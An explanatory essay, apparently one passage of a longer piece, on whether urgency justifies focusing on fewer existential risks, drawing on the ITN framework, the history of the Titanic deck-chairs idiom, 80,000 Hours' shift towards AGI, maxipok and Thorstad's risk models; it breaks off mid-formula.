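# Does urgency justify considering fewer options when prioritising existential risks?

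## What it means to narrow the options when time is short

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Nobody has enough money, skilled people or political attention to deal fully with all of them, so people working on these risks have to set priorities, which gets harder when one threat seems close. Some people respond to a close threat by concentrating on it and on the few measures that might stop it. Others think a short deadline is a poor reason to stop looking at other threats and measures. How far the two groups disagree depends on what they mean by "urgency" and "narrowing", since each word has several meanings.

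### Existential risk and urgency

Much of what worries people in the field is not extinction but disasters that humanity would survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several examples. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a small population might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently. The climate might change so much that the Earth could never again support as many people. Greaves, a philosopher, roughly defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large part of the expected value of humanity's future, where "expected" means averaged over the possible futures according to their probability. She suggests 90 per cent as a large part and thinks 50 would also be reasonable. Averaging allows the definition to include events whose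 effects might not be permanent. In the first year of a world dictatorship, for example, nobody could be certain that it would last forever, only that recovery had become very unlikely. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) gives a shorter definition, premature extinction or another irreversible outcome about as bad.

A decision is urgent when delay is harmful because a deadline is near and what follows can't be undone. A researcher who misses a grant deadline can apply again next year, so her decision isn't urgent in this sense. Extinction can't be undone, and any money saved for later would be worthless after it.

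How much delay matters depends on how long the work takes. If a threat will arrive in five years and the countermeasure takes one year to build, a team can wait until year three and still finish in time. If the countermeasure takes five years, any delay makes the team late. Delay also matters more for some kinds of work than others. According to a post from the Global Priorities Project, a research group on prioritisation, some work on existential risk, such as setting the course of the whole effort, is worth most early on, while other work is worth more later.

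The climate scientists Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, put the relation between harm and time into a formula for an emergency, E:

E = R × U = (p × D) × (τ / T)

R is risk, the probability p of a bad outcome multiplied by the damage D. U is urgency, the reaction time τ divided by T, the time left to intervene and avoid the outcome. With five years left, the one-year countermeasure has an urgency of 0.2 and the five-year countermeasure has an urgency of 1. If urgency is above 1, the response comes too late.

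Damage appears only in the risk term, so even an extremely destructive threat can score low on urgency if T is long compared with τ. Because damage alone could make the product large, Lenton and colleagues call a situation an emergency only if risk and urgency are both high. The formula is a weaker guide to action, because E keeps rising as T shrinks towards zero, even though by then prevention is out of reach and another year of work on it may achieve nothing.

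An asteroid impact could end humanity, but it isn't especially urgent to prevent, because the risk is spread roughly evenly over time, according to *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. On a utilitarian view, the scale of what humanity could lose can even be a reason to go slowly, if going slowly is safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry, estimated on utilitarian grounds that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. Other ethical views may yield a different figure.

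Conversely, the harm can be remote while the deadline is close. Lenton and colleagues wrote in 2019 that 1.5 °C of warming could doom the Greenland ice sheet, and that the world might reach that temperature as soon as 2030. The melting would raise sea level by about seven metres, but at 1.5 °C it could take 10,000 years. They argued that the time left to prevent tipping points in general might already be close to zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years. Urgency therefore depends on the last moment when action can change the outcome, which may come thousands of years before the worst damage.

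### Three ways to narrow

A group can narrow its options at three stages. It can narrow the agenda by considering fewer threats. It can narrow the search by examining fewer possible responses before choosing. Or, once it has chosen, it can commit most of its resources to one or a few responses.

Researchers who study government make similar distinctions. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, notes that limited attention and resources keep most problems off government agendas. He treats adopting a policy from among competing ideas as a separate phase, and implementing it as another, with its own obstacles. Many issues reach the agenda but never lead to a policy. Signé also reviews the political scientist John Kingdon's model, in which problems are recognised and solutions developed in independent streams that meet only in brief windows. Under that model, a government can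 be well informed about a threat but have barely considered how to respond, or have a detailed proposal ready but no interest in the problem.

So a person can favour narrowing at one stage and reject it at another. A foundation might choose a single threat, study every known response to it, and then put its whole budget into the best one. That is a narrow agenda, a wide search and a strong commitment. A ministry might keep ten threats on its register and, for each, adopt the first workable measure an official proposes. Its agenda is wide and its search barely exists. It is also possible to commit to one response while keeping many threats in mind, if the response helps against several of them. In Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, the example is preventing war between great powers, which would make it easier for countries to cooperate against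 many dangers. (This is a broad intervention, as opposed to a targeted one that aims at a specific risk.)

Greaves and Tarsney similarly separate the question of how many kinds of action can greatly improve the far future from the question of how much money such actions deserve. That amount might be less than 2 per cent of world output or more than half. They point out that a person can take the expansive side on one question and the minimal side on the other.

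A group that drops a threat also drops every response that was useful only against that threat, usually without examining any of them. If it drops only a response, the threat stays on the agenda and somebody may still think of a better response.

### The value of one more unit of work

People in this field usually compare threats by marginal value, which is the good that one more unit of money or work would do, given what others are already contributing. Even when a threat is enormous, one more person may do little good if thousands of capable people are already working on it.

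The reason is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so each further unit of effort tends to achieve less than the one before. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, a donor could have saved a life for roughly $300, at 2025 prices, by paying to vaccinate more children in sub-Saharan Africa. Gavi, the international vaccine fund, and similar organisations have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can instead increase inside an organisation, or on an issue with fewer than about a hundred people working on it, where an extra colleague may make the others more productive.

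The common tool for estimating marginal value is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that advised donors, and Owen Cotton-Barratt produced a quantitative version in late 2014. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry sets out the three factors with their units:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
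- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar, which is marginal value. The other terms cancel: "% of the problem solved" appears in both importance and tractability, and "% increase in resources" appears in both tractability and neglectedness.

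The framework works best if returns diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. Tractability, the share solved by a given percentage increase in effort, is then a constant, k. If x people already work on a problem, one more raises the total by a fraction 1/x, so the marginal value is importance × k / x. Other things being equal, a newcomer adds a tenth as much value to a problem with ten times as many people on it.

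How a problem ranks depends on where one draws its boundary. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns about this with the example of malaria, which looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is one of the more promising parts of global health. Somebody who wants a threat to rank first can narrow it to its most promising part and compare that with rival threats taken whole. Neglect can also mislead, as with preventing the causes of ageing, which few people work on partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

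The larger gap for this question is that none of the three factors includes a deadline. 80,000 Hours admits it has no general way to handle problems that will receive much more effort in future than they do now. Anyone who wants the framework to reflect a deadline has to add it themselves, for instance by counting only work that can be finished in time when assessing tractability.

### A team of ten

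A hypothetical team of ten people has funding for five years, or fifty person-years of work, and is considering three threats. The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. For every threat, 1 per cent more work solves 0.1 per cent of the problem.

| Threat | Timing | Existential risk removed if solved (percentage points) | People already at work | Reduction per extra person (percentage points) |
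|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Preventable only in the next five years | 3 | 300 | 0.0010 |
| Nuclear war | Equally likely in any year | 2 | 250 | 0.0008 |
| Extreme climate change | Point of no return in thirty years | 3 | 1,500 | 0.0002 |

For the pandemic, solving 1 per cent of the problem removes 0.03 percentage points of risk, and one person adds a third of 1 per cent to the workforce. So the product is 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.333, or about 0.001. Climate change is just as serious in this example, but five times as many people already work on it. The calculation doesn't use the timing column.

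The team first has to decide which threats to work on. It can put all ten people on the pandemic or divide them among all three threats.

Suppose the team chooses the pandemic and knows of twelve possible responses, from screening orders for synthetic DNA to stockpiling protective equipment. Examining each one properly takes the whole team a month. Examining only the three best-known responses would take three months, or 2.5 person-years, while examining all twelve would take a year and use a fifth of the budget. During the longer search, the team would also lose any response that needs four and a half years to carry out, because it would have to start within six months. If the team had kept all three threats, with twelve responses to each, a full search would take three years and leave only two to carry out a response.

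After the full search, forty person-years remain for the pandemic. The team can spend them all on the response that looks best, or spend ten on each of four responses.

These choices combine in many ways. One team might drop two of three threats, examine twelve responses to the third and commit to one, which narrows the threats and the final choice but not the responses it examines. Another might keep all three threats and adopt the most familiar response to each. An observer could reasonably call either team focused or open-minded.

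### The two positions

People who agree that time is short can still disagree about whether to consider fewer options. Koehler and colleagues divide those who expect the next few decades to be decisive by whether they think they know where the decisive moments lie.

Concentration means that when a catastrophe is near and irreversible, effort should go to the gravest threat and the few responses that might stop it in time.

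*Breadth* is the view that even when a catastrophe is near and irreversible, more threats should stay on the agenda and more responses should be considered, although this leaves less for the leading one.

They part on these points:

- how to divide a fixed budget among several risks
- whether a nearer deadline makes work on a threat more valuable, which involves timelines, the estimates of when a threat will arrive
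- how many responses to examine when there is little time
- what time pressure does to the judgement of the people and organisations that must choose
- whether attention to one threat takes attention from others
- whether the deadline is fixed, and who gets to declare it

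## How the Titanic has been used to argue for both sides

The liner Titanic struck an iceberg in the North Atlantic on 14 April 1912 and sank two hours and forty minutes later. People who favour concentration sometimes dismiss work on a lesser problem as rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Others have used the same phrase to criticise work on single problems, and two writers on innovation use the sinking to argue for a wider search. Survivors' testimony from 1912 only partly supports each of these uses.

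### The history of the phrase

The earliest known version of the saying about deckchairs on the Titanic describes fighting for a chair rather than rearranging them. Elizabeth Carpenter, the departing press secretary of the First Lady, Lady Bird Johnson, used it in a farewell speech in Washington on 16 January 1969. She said the new White House staff's scramble for offices near the president's was "like fighting for a deck chair on the Titanic". Word Histories' *to rearrange the deckchairs on the Titanic* (2026) lists this as the first use and suggests that Carpenter may have coined it. Within months, American newspapers were printing the joke about county politics in New Jersey, college football fixtures and politics in South Vietnam.

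The verb in the phrase changed at the end of 1969. Barry Popik's *Rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic* includes an example from the Charleston Gazette of 29 December, which quoted a clergyman who thought the church reforms of the time were only "shuffling deck chairs on the Titanic". Two weeks later, in a letter to a Melbourne newspaper, the architect Neil Clerehan likened moves to preserve a Catholic college to the "re-arrangement" of the chairs, and admitted that the comparison was unoriginal.

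Researchers took a long time to trace the phrase back this far. Shapiro (2007), in *REARRANGING DECK CHAIRS ON THE TITANIC*, presented an example from April 1970 as older than the one in the Yale Book of Quotations, which he edits. Ten weeks later Goranson (2007), in *deck chairs on the Titanic*, reported an example from December 1969 that a colleague had found, and suggested Carpenter's speech as a possible influence. Garson, in *Titanic deck chairs precursor?*, showed that an apparent 1944 example in a newspaper database comes from a page that dates from 1985.

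Rogers Morton's version, which the Oxford Dictionary of Quotations records, came later still. Morton was managing President Gerald Ford's 1976 campaign, which had lost five of the last six primaries. The Washington Post of 16 May quoted him as saying, "I'm not going to rearrange the furniture on the deck of the Titanic."

The idiom has two definitions, and the difference matters for setting priorities. Word Histories defines it as pointless activity in the face of disaster. If the ship will sink whatever anyone does, no job on board is better than another, so there is no reason to move people between jobs. Morton's remark reads most naturally in this sense. *Rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic*, an entry on a website about phrases, defines the idiom as busying oneself with something trivial while ignoring something much more important. An argument for concentration needs this second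 definition, because it has to point to something better that people could be doing.

### Opposite targets

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but many people working on AI policy objected. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper that Luke Thorburn co-wrote, describes the dispute through two stereotypes, which it then rejects. In these stereotypes, the "Ethics" camp cares mainly about social harms such as bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers, while the "Alignment" camp cares mainly about human extinction and worries that dealing only with those harms might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

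Because of the word "solely", the complaint is milder than it first sounds. It applies to an agenda that omits the gravest threat, and leaves room for work on present harms alongside it. The paper also suggests that the main real difference between the two groups is how likely they think it is that AI will escape human control. Disputes about urgency and resources follow from that. Somebody who thinks the chance is negligible doesn't believe the ship is sinking, so the comparison gives them no new reason to change their work. (The Ethics side has a complaint of its own, that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms.)

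In an online exchange with effective altruists, an advocate of the "metacrisis" view used the phrase for nearly the opposite purpose. On this view, ecological, economic and political crises share root causes and make one another worse, so a project can meet its own goals and still achieve very little. The advocate's example was saving lives while the system that supports life is failing. The advocate proposed broad alternatives: better governance, economic reform, and more resilient food and energy supplies. Yet the advocate expressed no less urgency than Alignment does, and estimated a 50 per cent chance that civilisation would irreversibly lose capacity within thirty years. Another participant asked for specific examples in place of the metaphor.

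An early use of the phrase made a similar argument. In June 1972, a Village Voice writer quoted by Barry Popik said that teaching kindergarten was simply rearranging the deck chairs as long as the United States was bombing Vietnam and General Motors was profiting from pollution. The Alignment complaint would shift effort from scattered harms to one threat, while the kindergarten and metacrisis versions would shift it from separate good works to the whole system. People have to decide what the disaster is before they can call other work trivial, and the phrase doesn't help them decide.

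### The iceberg as a refuge

In *Find Innovation Where You Least Expect It* (2015), McCaffrey and Pearson argue that the Titanic's crew did not look widely enough for options. About 2,200 people were aboard and 705 survived. They suggest that more might have lived if the crew had seen the iceberg as a place of safety as well as the cause of the disaster. By their account, it was about 400 feet long and rose high above the water. Lifeboats might have carried people to it to look for a flat spot, or the ship, which could still move for a while, might have pulled close enough for people to climb on.

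The idea is older than their article. Domb (2003), in *Titanic TRIZ*, described an exercise she had used since at least 1999 to teach TRIZ, a method of inventive problem-solving. Her students had to save everyone on board using only the materials, energy and space they could find on the ship and around it. One suggestion was to smear lard from the kitchen on people's skin as insulation. The one Domb called a breakthrough was to steam back towards the iceberg and shuttle people to it by lifeboat, with mattresses and fur coats to keep them warm until help came.

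McCaffrey attributes missed solutions to functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the usual use of an object or its parts. He developed a remedy called the generic parts technique, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem?* explains it with a puzzle. A person has two steel rings, a candle and a match, and must join the rings into a figure of eight. Melted wax is too weak to hold them. The technique is to break each object into parts and ask whether each part can be broken down further and whether its description implies a use. The word "wick" implies burning, but a person who thinks of the wick as string can pull it out of the candle and tie the rings together.

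*Innovation Relies on the Obscure* (2012) reports McCaffrey's test of the technique on eight problems. The trained group solved more than 80 per cent of them, which was 67 per cent more on average than an untrained control group, so the control group must have solved roughly half. McCaffrey also studied 1,001 historic inventions and found that every one depended on a feature or function that people had overlooked. That sample contains only successes, so it can't show how often an overlooked feature looks promising but leads nowhere.

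In a later experiment with 94 undergraduates, those trained in the technique listed fewer unusual uses for an umbrella than a control group did (Akao, Yamakawa and Kiyokawa, 2018, *Effectiveness of generic-parts technique in idea generation*). The trained group had practised by drawing diagrams of objects, while the control group had written down the first word that came to mind for each of 180 words. Free association may itself loosen people's thinking, so the control task could account for part of the gap. Still, the result fits a narrower reading of McCaffrey's experiment, that the technique helps people find a solution when a puzzle is designed to have one, whereas people working on an existential risk cannot be sure one exists.

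### Whether the iceberg could have saved anyone

Ice has saved shipwrecked people before. In April 1849 the emigrant ship Hannah struck ice in the Gulf of St Lawrence and sank in forty minutes. Crew members helped passengers on to a floe. Another ship picked up nearly 130 people the next day, but 49 died, some from cold on the ice. The Hannah's passengers, however, had a floe beside the ship's bow.

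The Titanic's crew would first have had to find their iceberg on a moonless night. Joseph Boxhall, one of the ship's officers, told the United States Senate Inquiry that he was not very sure he had seen it after the collision. He described a small black mass lying "very, very low" in the water. This is hard to reconcile with McCaffrey and Pearson's high iceberg, but his uncertainty makes his account weak evidence of its height. The captain of the Carpathia, the ship that rescued the survivors, told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that he saw an iceberg ahead as he approached one of the lifeboats, and found at daylight that it was about a quarter of a mile away. People in that lifeboat had called out that they had only one seaman and couldn't handle the boat. Ferrying passengers to an iceberg would have required boats that could find a landing place, unload in the dark and come back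 for more.

There was also little time. The crew began loading the boats about 40 minutes after the collision, and the first boat left at 12.45 a.m., 65 minutes after the collision and about 95 minutes before the ship sank. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why didn't the Titanic's personnel evacuate to the iceberg?* points out that the crew had at least planned for lifeboats, whereas nobody had planned to put people on an iceberg.

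Many passengers didn't believe they were in danger. In the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Charles Joughin*, the ship's chief baker recalls that when lifeboat No. 10 was half full, women ran away from it and said they were safer where they were. He and a few others went down a deck, brought women and children up by force and threw them into the boat. People who refused to board a lifeboat would probably not have agreed to spend the night on an iceberg. A boat might have landed a few strong passengers there, but it seems very unlikely that most of those who died could have been saved this way.

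Filling the lifeboats would have been a surer way to save more people, and it required no new idea. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived*, the 20 boats had room for 1,178 people, about 470 more than survived. By the inquiry's figures, which Dummies lists boat by boat, the first six had room for 365 people but left with 197. Even with every seat filled, about a thousand people would have been left without one, and once the ship was at sea, only an unfamiliar response could have helped them.

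Preparation could have done more than either approach. In the *Final Arguments* of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, a lawyer, Mr Scanlan, argued that trained officers and crews could have launched enough lifeboats to rescue everyone. The lifeboats had only 1,178 places for about 2,200 people, so this would have required more boats as well as more training, and the owners would have had to arrange both before the ship sailed.

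### The baker's deck chairs

There is no evidence that anyone rearranged deck chairs while the Titanic sank, but Joughin threw about fifty of them overboard. He had sent his thirteen bakers up with bread for the lifeboats, and the crew list put him in charge of No. 10. He waited for an order to board it, but the officer sent two sailors and a steward instead. When all the boats had gone, Joughin went down to B deck and threw the chairs out through the large ports. He saw nobody else doing this. When the lawyer questioning him suggested that he wanted to give people something to cling to, Joughin replied, "I was looking out for something for myself, Sir."

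So the story holds up, though it rests on Joughin's word alone, and his motive was less noble than in some retellings. He doesn't seem to have used any of the chairs himself. He told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that he paddled and trod water in his lifebelt for over two hours, and took hold of nothing until he reached a collapsible boat floating on its side. According to the phrase website's entry, the chairs did little for anyone else either, because the water was cold enough to kill quickly.

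His testimony still weakens the idiom. Deck chairs stand for triviality because people think of them as seats, but Joughin saw that they would float, just as McCaffrey's subjects learned to see a wick as string. Whether a task is a waste also depends on what else the person could achieve at that moment. At 12.45, when more than half the places in the first boat were empty, a steward tidying chairs could have been helping passengers into it, and the usual rebuke would have been fair. By the time Joughin reached B deck, the last boat had gone. Throwing chairs overboard probably had a low chance of saving anyone, but he could do little that was more useful.

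### What the picture assumes

Anyone who uses the Titanic to argue for dropping other work is assuming that there is one known threat, people know how long they have, any person can be moved to the task that matters, and the remedy is obvious.

The first assumption fails for existential risks taken together. A world that prevents a nuclear war can still suffer an engineered pandemic. Even in 1912 the sinking wasn't the only danger, since the captain of the Carpathia had to avoid an iceberg while hurrying to the survivors.

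A known deadline is also rare. Domb had to write one into her exercise. She told her students that the ship would sink in two hours, that its officers knew this and that the nearest rescue ship was four hours away. The women who ran from boat No. 10 had no such information. For existential risks, even one person's estimate of when disaster will come can span most of a century. The metacrisis advocate who gave a 50 per cent chance of collapse within thirty years also gave 80 per cent within fifty years and 95 per cent within a hundred.

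Some people can change tasks more easily than others. The bakers could carry bread to the boats with no training, but Joughin admitted to the inquiry that he was "not skilled in boats", although he was the nominal captain of one. A researcher who studies bias in AI systems may be able to switch within months to working on how to control them. Giving up her class doesn't make a kindergarten teacher useful in ending a war. Donors can usually move their money more easily than specialists can change fields.

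The analogy assumes an obvious remedy, and this is the assumption most relevant to how widely to search. Everybody on the Titanic knew what lifeboats were for, although there were too few of them. Some existential risks have partial remedies that are nearly as familiar, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and for those risks the analogy is a reasonable argument for getting on with the work. Researchers still disagree about which measures would keep advanced AI under human control, so someone who leaves another problem to work on AI may first have to help find a response.

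## The case for concentrating on the gravest threat

The serious argument for concentration doesn't depend on a comparison with a sinking ship. Its holders reason from four premises:

1. An existential catastrophe would cost so much more than any other misfortune that even a small cut in its probability outweighs most other goods.
2. Ways of doing good differ enormously in how much they achieve, so a person who picks a merely decent one gives up most of the good she could have done.
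3. Little time remains before the catastrophe, and few capable people are free to work on it.
4. Work on a lesser problem uses up hours and money that the gravest one needed, and nobody can make up the loss after the deadline.

They conclude that anyone who can help with the gravest threat should do so and leave other problems alone, at least for now.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours holds a version of all four. In its May 2026 strategy, it ranks the dangers of advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026). Its staff expect that by 2040, and potentially much sooner, AI systems will be able to do most economically valuable mental work. They think such systems could lead to human extinction or leave humanity unable to shape its own future. By their count, only a few thousand people work on the issue, compared with millions on conventional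 social issues. They also believe people can still influence the outcome because the laws, norms and institutions around AI are only now taking shape.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise. If the top problem were only slightly more pressing than the fifth, someone who chose the fifth would lose little, and there would be no strong reason to drop it. 80,000 Hours assumes huge differences in impact between careers, but the size of the gap between problems is a judgement, and its staff say they don't take their expected-value calculations literally.

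### Maxipok

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the first premise into a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone following the rule compares actions only by how much each raises that probability. They can ignore how good the OK outcome is, how soon humanity reaches it, and any benefit to people alive now that doesn't change the probability.

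Suppose one project raises the chance of an OK outcome from 80 to 81 per cent, while another leaves the chance at 80 per cent but makes every OK future 10 per cent better. Maxipok favours the first. But if an ordinary OK future is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, the second has the higher expected value, at 0.88 (0.80 × 1.1) compared with 0.81. Maxipok is therefore a good guide to expected value only if OK futures are about equally good or nobody can do much to improve them. MacAskill and Assadi dispute that either condition holds. Bostrom accepted that there are other moral ends, but defended maxipok as an aid to setting priorities, arguing that altruism is too scarce to spread over many less effective projects.

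Maxipok also doesn't specify which existential threat to work on. A one-point cut in risk counts the same whether it comes from pandemics or AI. If the hypothetical team of ten followed the rule, it would turn down work on poverty that had no effect on existential risk. It would still have to compare the pandemic with nuclear war, and it could end up working on both.

### The decision of 80,000 Hours

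On 20 March 2025 the chief executive of the charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate its proactive effort on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. The charity had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but had continued to publish on many others.

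Bowerman gave three main reasons. First, AGI by 2030 was plausible, though far from guaranteed, which was much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Second, there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed. Third, a careers organisation was well placed to bring more people into the field during that time. A further, practical reason was that the charity didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well and wanted to do that first.

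80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research into careers outside AI, put less work into building the effective altruism movement, and publish no new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. About 12 of its 38 main podcast episodes in 2024 were about AI, and the podcast team expected the share to be around 80 per cent over the next two years.

80,000 Hours kept its old articles online, went ahead with a general career guide as a printed book, and continued to list jobs in other fields, although it applied a higher standard to them and spent less time looking for openings in global health, animal welfare and climate. It treated the job board differently from new articles because adding a job outside AI took hardly anything away from the AI listings, whereas each article on another subject meant one fewer on AI. The fourth premise was therefore true of the writers but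 barely true of the job board.

Under the new boundary, staff would choose topics by how much the work helped AI to go better, rather than how closely it was related to AI. Work on pandemics could therefore qualify where AI made them more likely. The announcement also invited others to set up careers services for biosecurity and nuclear security, and denied that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

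### Objections and replies

Plenty of readers welcomed the change. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared the charity's worries about AI.

One commenter, zdgroff, worked on AI full-time but thought a central organisation shouldn't commit entirely to one cause when it is so uncertain which matters most. zdgroff argued that ranking existential risk first probably requires giving great weight to the far future, and might even require what philosophers call fanaticism, letting a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh everything else. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that the risks from AGI are high enough to come first without fanaticism, though a person may need to care somewhat about future beings. The disagreement was fairly mild, but zdgroff thought the worry plausible enough that an organisation with a general readership shouldn't overwhelmingly prioritise AGI.

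Others expected the charity to lose part of its audience. According to a survey that zdgroff cited, about 30 per cent of effective altruists would not have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. An organiser at the University of Chicago said the group there would probably stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. A co-founder of a French giving initiative had found effective altruism through the charity's general careers advice, and would have skipped a website about AI. He had since made AI the largest part of his donations. If his case is typical, a narrower front page could mean fewer future supporters for AI work. The staff accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped to reach older people and people motivated by urgency. They also thought they owed it to readers to be frank about how pressing they believed AI to be, and one reader agreed that this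 was better than "the mere appearance of openness".

A further complaint was that nobody would cover the other causes. One commenter argued that a multi-cause careers service with thirteen years of accumulated trust is hard to replace, so the AI work should have had a separate name. Staff answered that the real decision was how to use the people and website they already had, and that building a second audience would take time they might not have. Another reader pointed out that careers advice isn't a natural monopoly, since two smaller services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, were already running. Both points depend on how fast others could fill each gap. One commenter reasoned that somebody should advise across all causes and that 80,000 Hours was the best candidate. Another substituted "AI" for "all causes" in that argument and reached the opposite conclusion.

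Geoffrey Miller saw no credible way for AGI to go well, so he thought that helping people prepare for it amounted to rearranging deck chairs, and that the charity should have been campaigning to shut development down. Arden Koehler, who runs the charity's website, was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI but more pessimistic about getting the whole world to stop developing it. Although they agreed on which threat came first, they still disagreed about how to respond to it.

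In its announcement, 80,000 Hours described the new strategy as a bet that might fail. It promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but named no threshold for changing course. A forum user, untanglerfish, asked it to set one publicly. For example, the charity could commit to returning to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The aim was to reassure people in other fields that the charity would drop its narrower focus if the emergency ended.

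### From 2025 to late 2026

The audience grew after the change. By the middle of 2025, people had already spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' material as in all of 2024, according to the charity's review. Most of the growth came from video, including a film about the *AI 2027* scenario that had 5.1 million views. This is limited evidence against the fear that the charity would lose its audience, because total hours can rise even if some people leave, and the charity suspected that its YouTube audience might be less engaged than its audience elsewhere. Its *Half-year update*, which covers late 2025, records a fall in website visits and attributes it mainly to reduced marketing.

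80,000 Hours has also moved its estimate of the deadline. Until January 2026, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the version of the announcement on the organisation's website, referred to "AGI by 2030". It now refers to AGI within the next decade, and according to a footnote, the staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. Keeping the same strategy may well be reasonable, since a few years' difference leaves the other reasons for it intact, but without a published condition for changing it, nobody outside could tell how long a delay would have been enough to do so.

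By the autumn of 2026 the tone was far more urgent. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists twelve newsletter posts between 24 September and 30 November, all about AI. In the last of these, *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez, a host of the charity's podcast, asks people working on other important problems to stop and move to AI safety. When such people asked her whether to switch, she used to answer "Yeah, maybe". Now she thinks a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, although she allows there may be more time.

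To show the effect of waiting, Rodriguez borrows a calculation from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the charity. If only a year remains and switching takes three months, a person has nine useful months. Delaying the switch by one month loses a ninth of them, or about 11 per cent. The figure depends heavily on how much time remains. With five years left, there would be 57 useful months, and the same delay would lose less than 2 per cent of them.

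Rodriguez adds that people can go back to their old causes if humanity gets through. But a child who dies of malaria in 2027 won't benefit from their return, so some of the harm from leaving those causes would be permanent. The request also depends on people being able to switch. The charity's own advisers report that people who look into switching drop out reasonably often once they see how much work it takes.

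### Thorstad's objection

People who argue for concentration often give high estimates of risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. But the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) shows in *High risk, low reward* that, under a range of assumptions, a higher risk doesn't make reducing it more valuable, and can even make that work less valuable.

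His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, has three assumptions. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Each century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. And every catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is then (1 − r)^i, and the expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

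At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival secures this century's value, v, plus the expected value of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is the extra chance multiplied by what it secures:

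gain = fr × v/r = fv

Halving a risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the expected future in the same proportion. Halving a risk of 20 per cent adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival and protects a future worth five centuries on average, so the gain is 0.5v, where v is the value of one century. Halving a risk of 2 per cent adds one point and protects fifty centuries, so the gain is also 0.5v.

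On this model, reducing risk in this century alone can't be worth more than v, the value of a century of human life. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts the risk by a trillionth of its size. That action is worth a trillionth of v, and lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

He then relaxes the assumptions, and high risk still lowers the value of reducing it. If each reduction is a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is a hundred times smaller at a risk of 20 per cent than at 0.2 per cent. If the value of successive centuries grows linearly, a 10 per cent cut is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20 per cent and 50v at 0.2 per cent. Even lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only five-ninths of v if the risk started at 20 per cent.

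The objection is limited, because v is the value of a whole century for everyone alive in it. A government that could cut this century's risk by a tenth would gain the equivalent of ten years of all human life, which few other projects could match. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today. Several commenters on the 80,000 Hours announcement similarly argued that nobody needs a theory about the far future to object to everyone being killed. If a person counts only this century, the gain is frv, which does rise with the risk. But it never exceeds fv, so work on AI has to be weighed against malaria prevention and animal welfare like any other cause, and its advocates can no longer claim that the stakes dwarf everything else.

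### A short time of perils

The best reply drops the assumption that risk stays the same. Its defenders, who trace the view to the astronomer Carl Sagan, argue that humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to control them. They think risk is high now but will fall steeply if humanity survives this "time of perils", so surviving it would secure an extremely long future.

Thorstad models the idea with a dangerous period of N centuries at risk r, followed by a permanently lower risk, which can be written s. The safe future is worth S = v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

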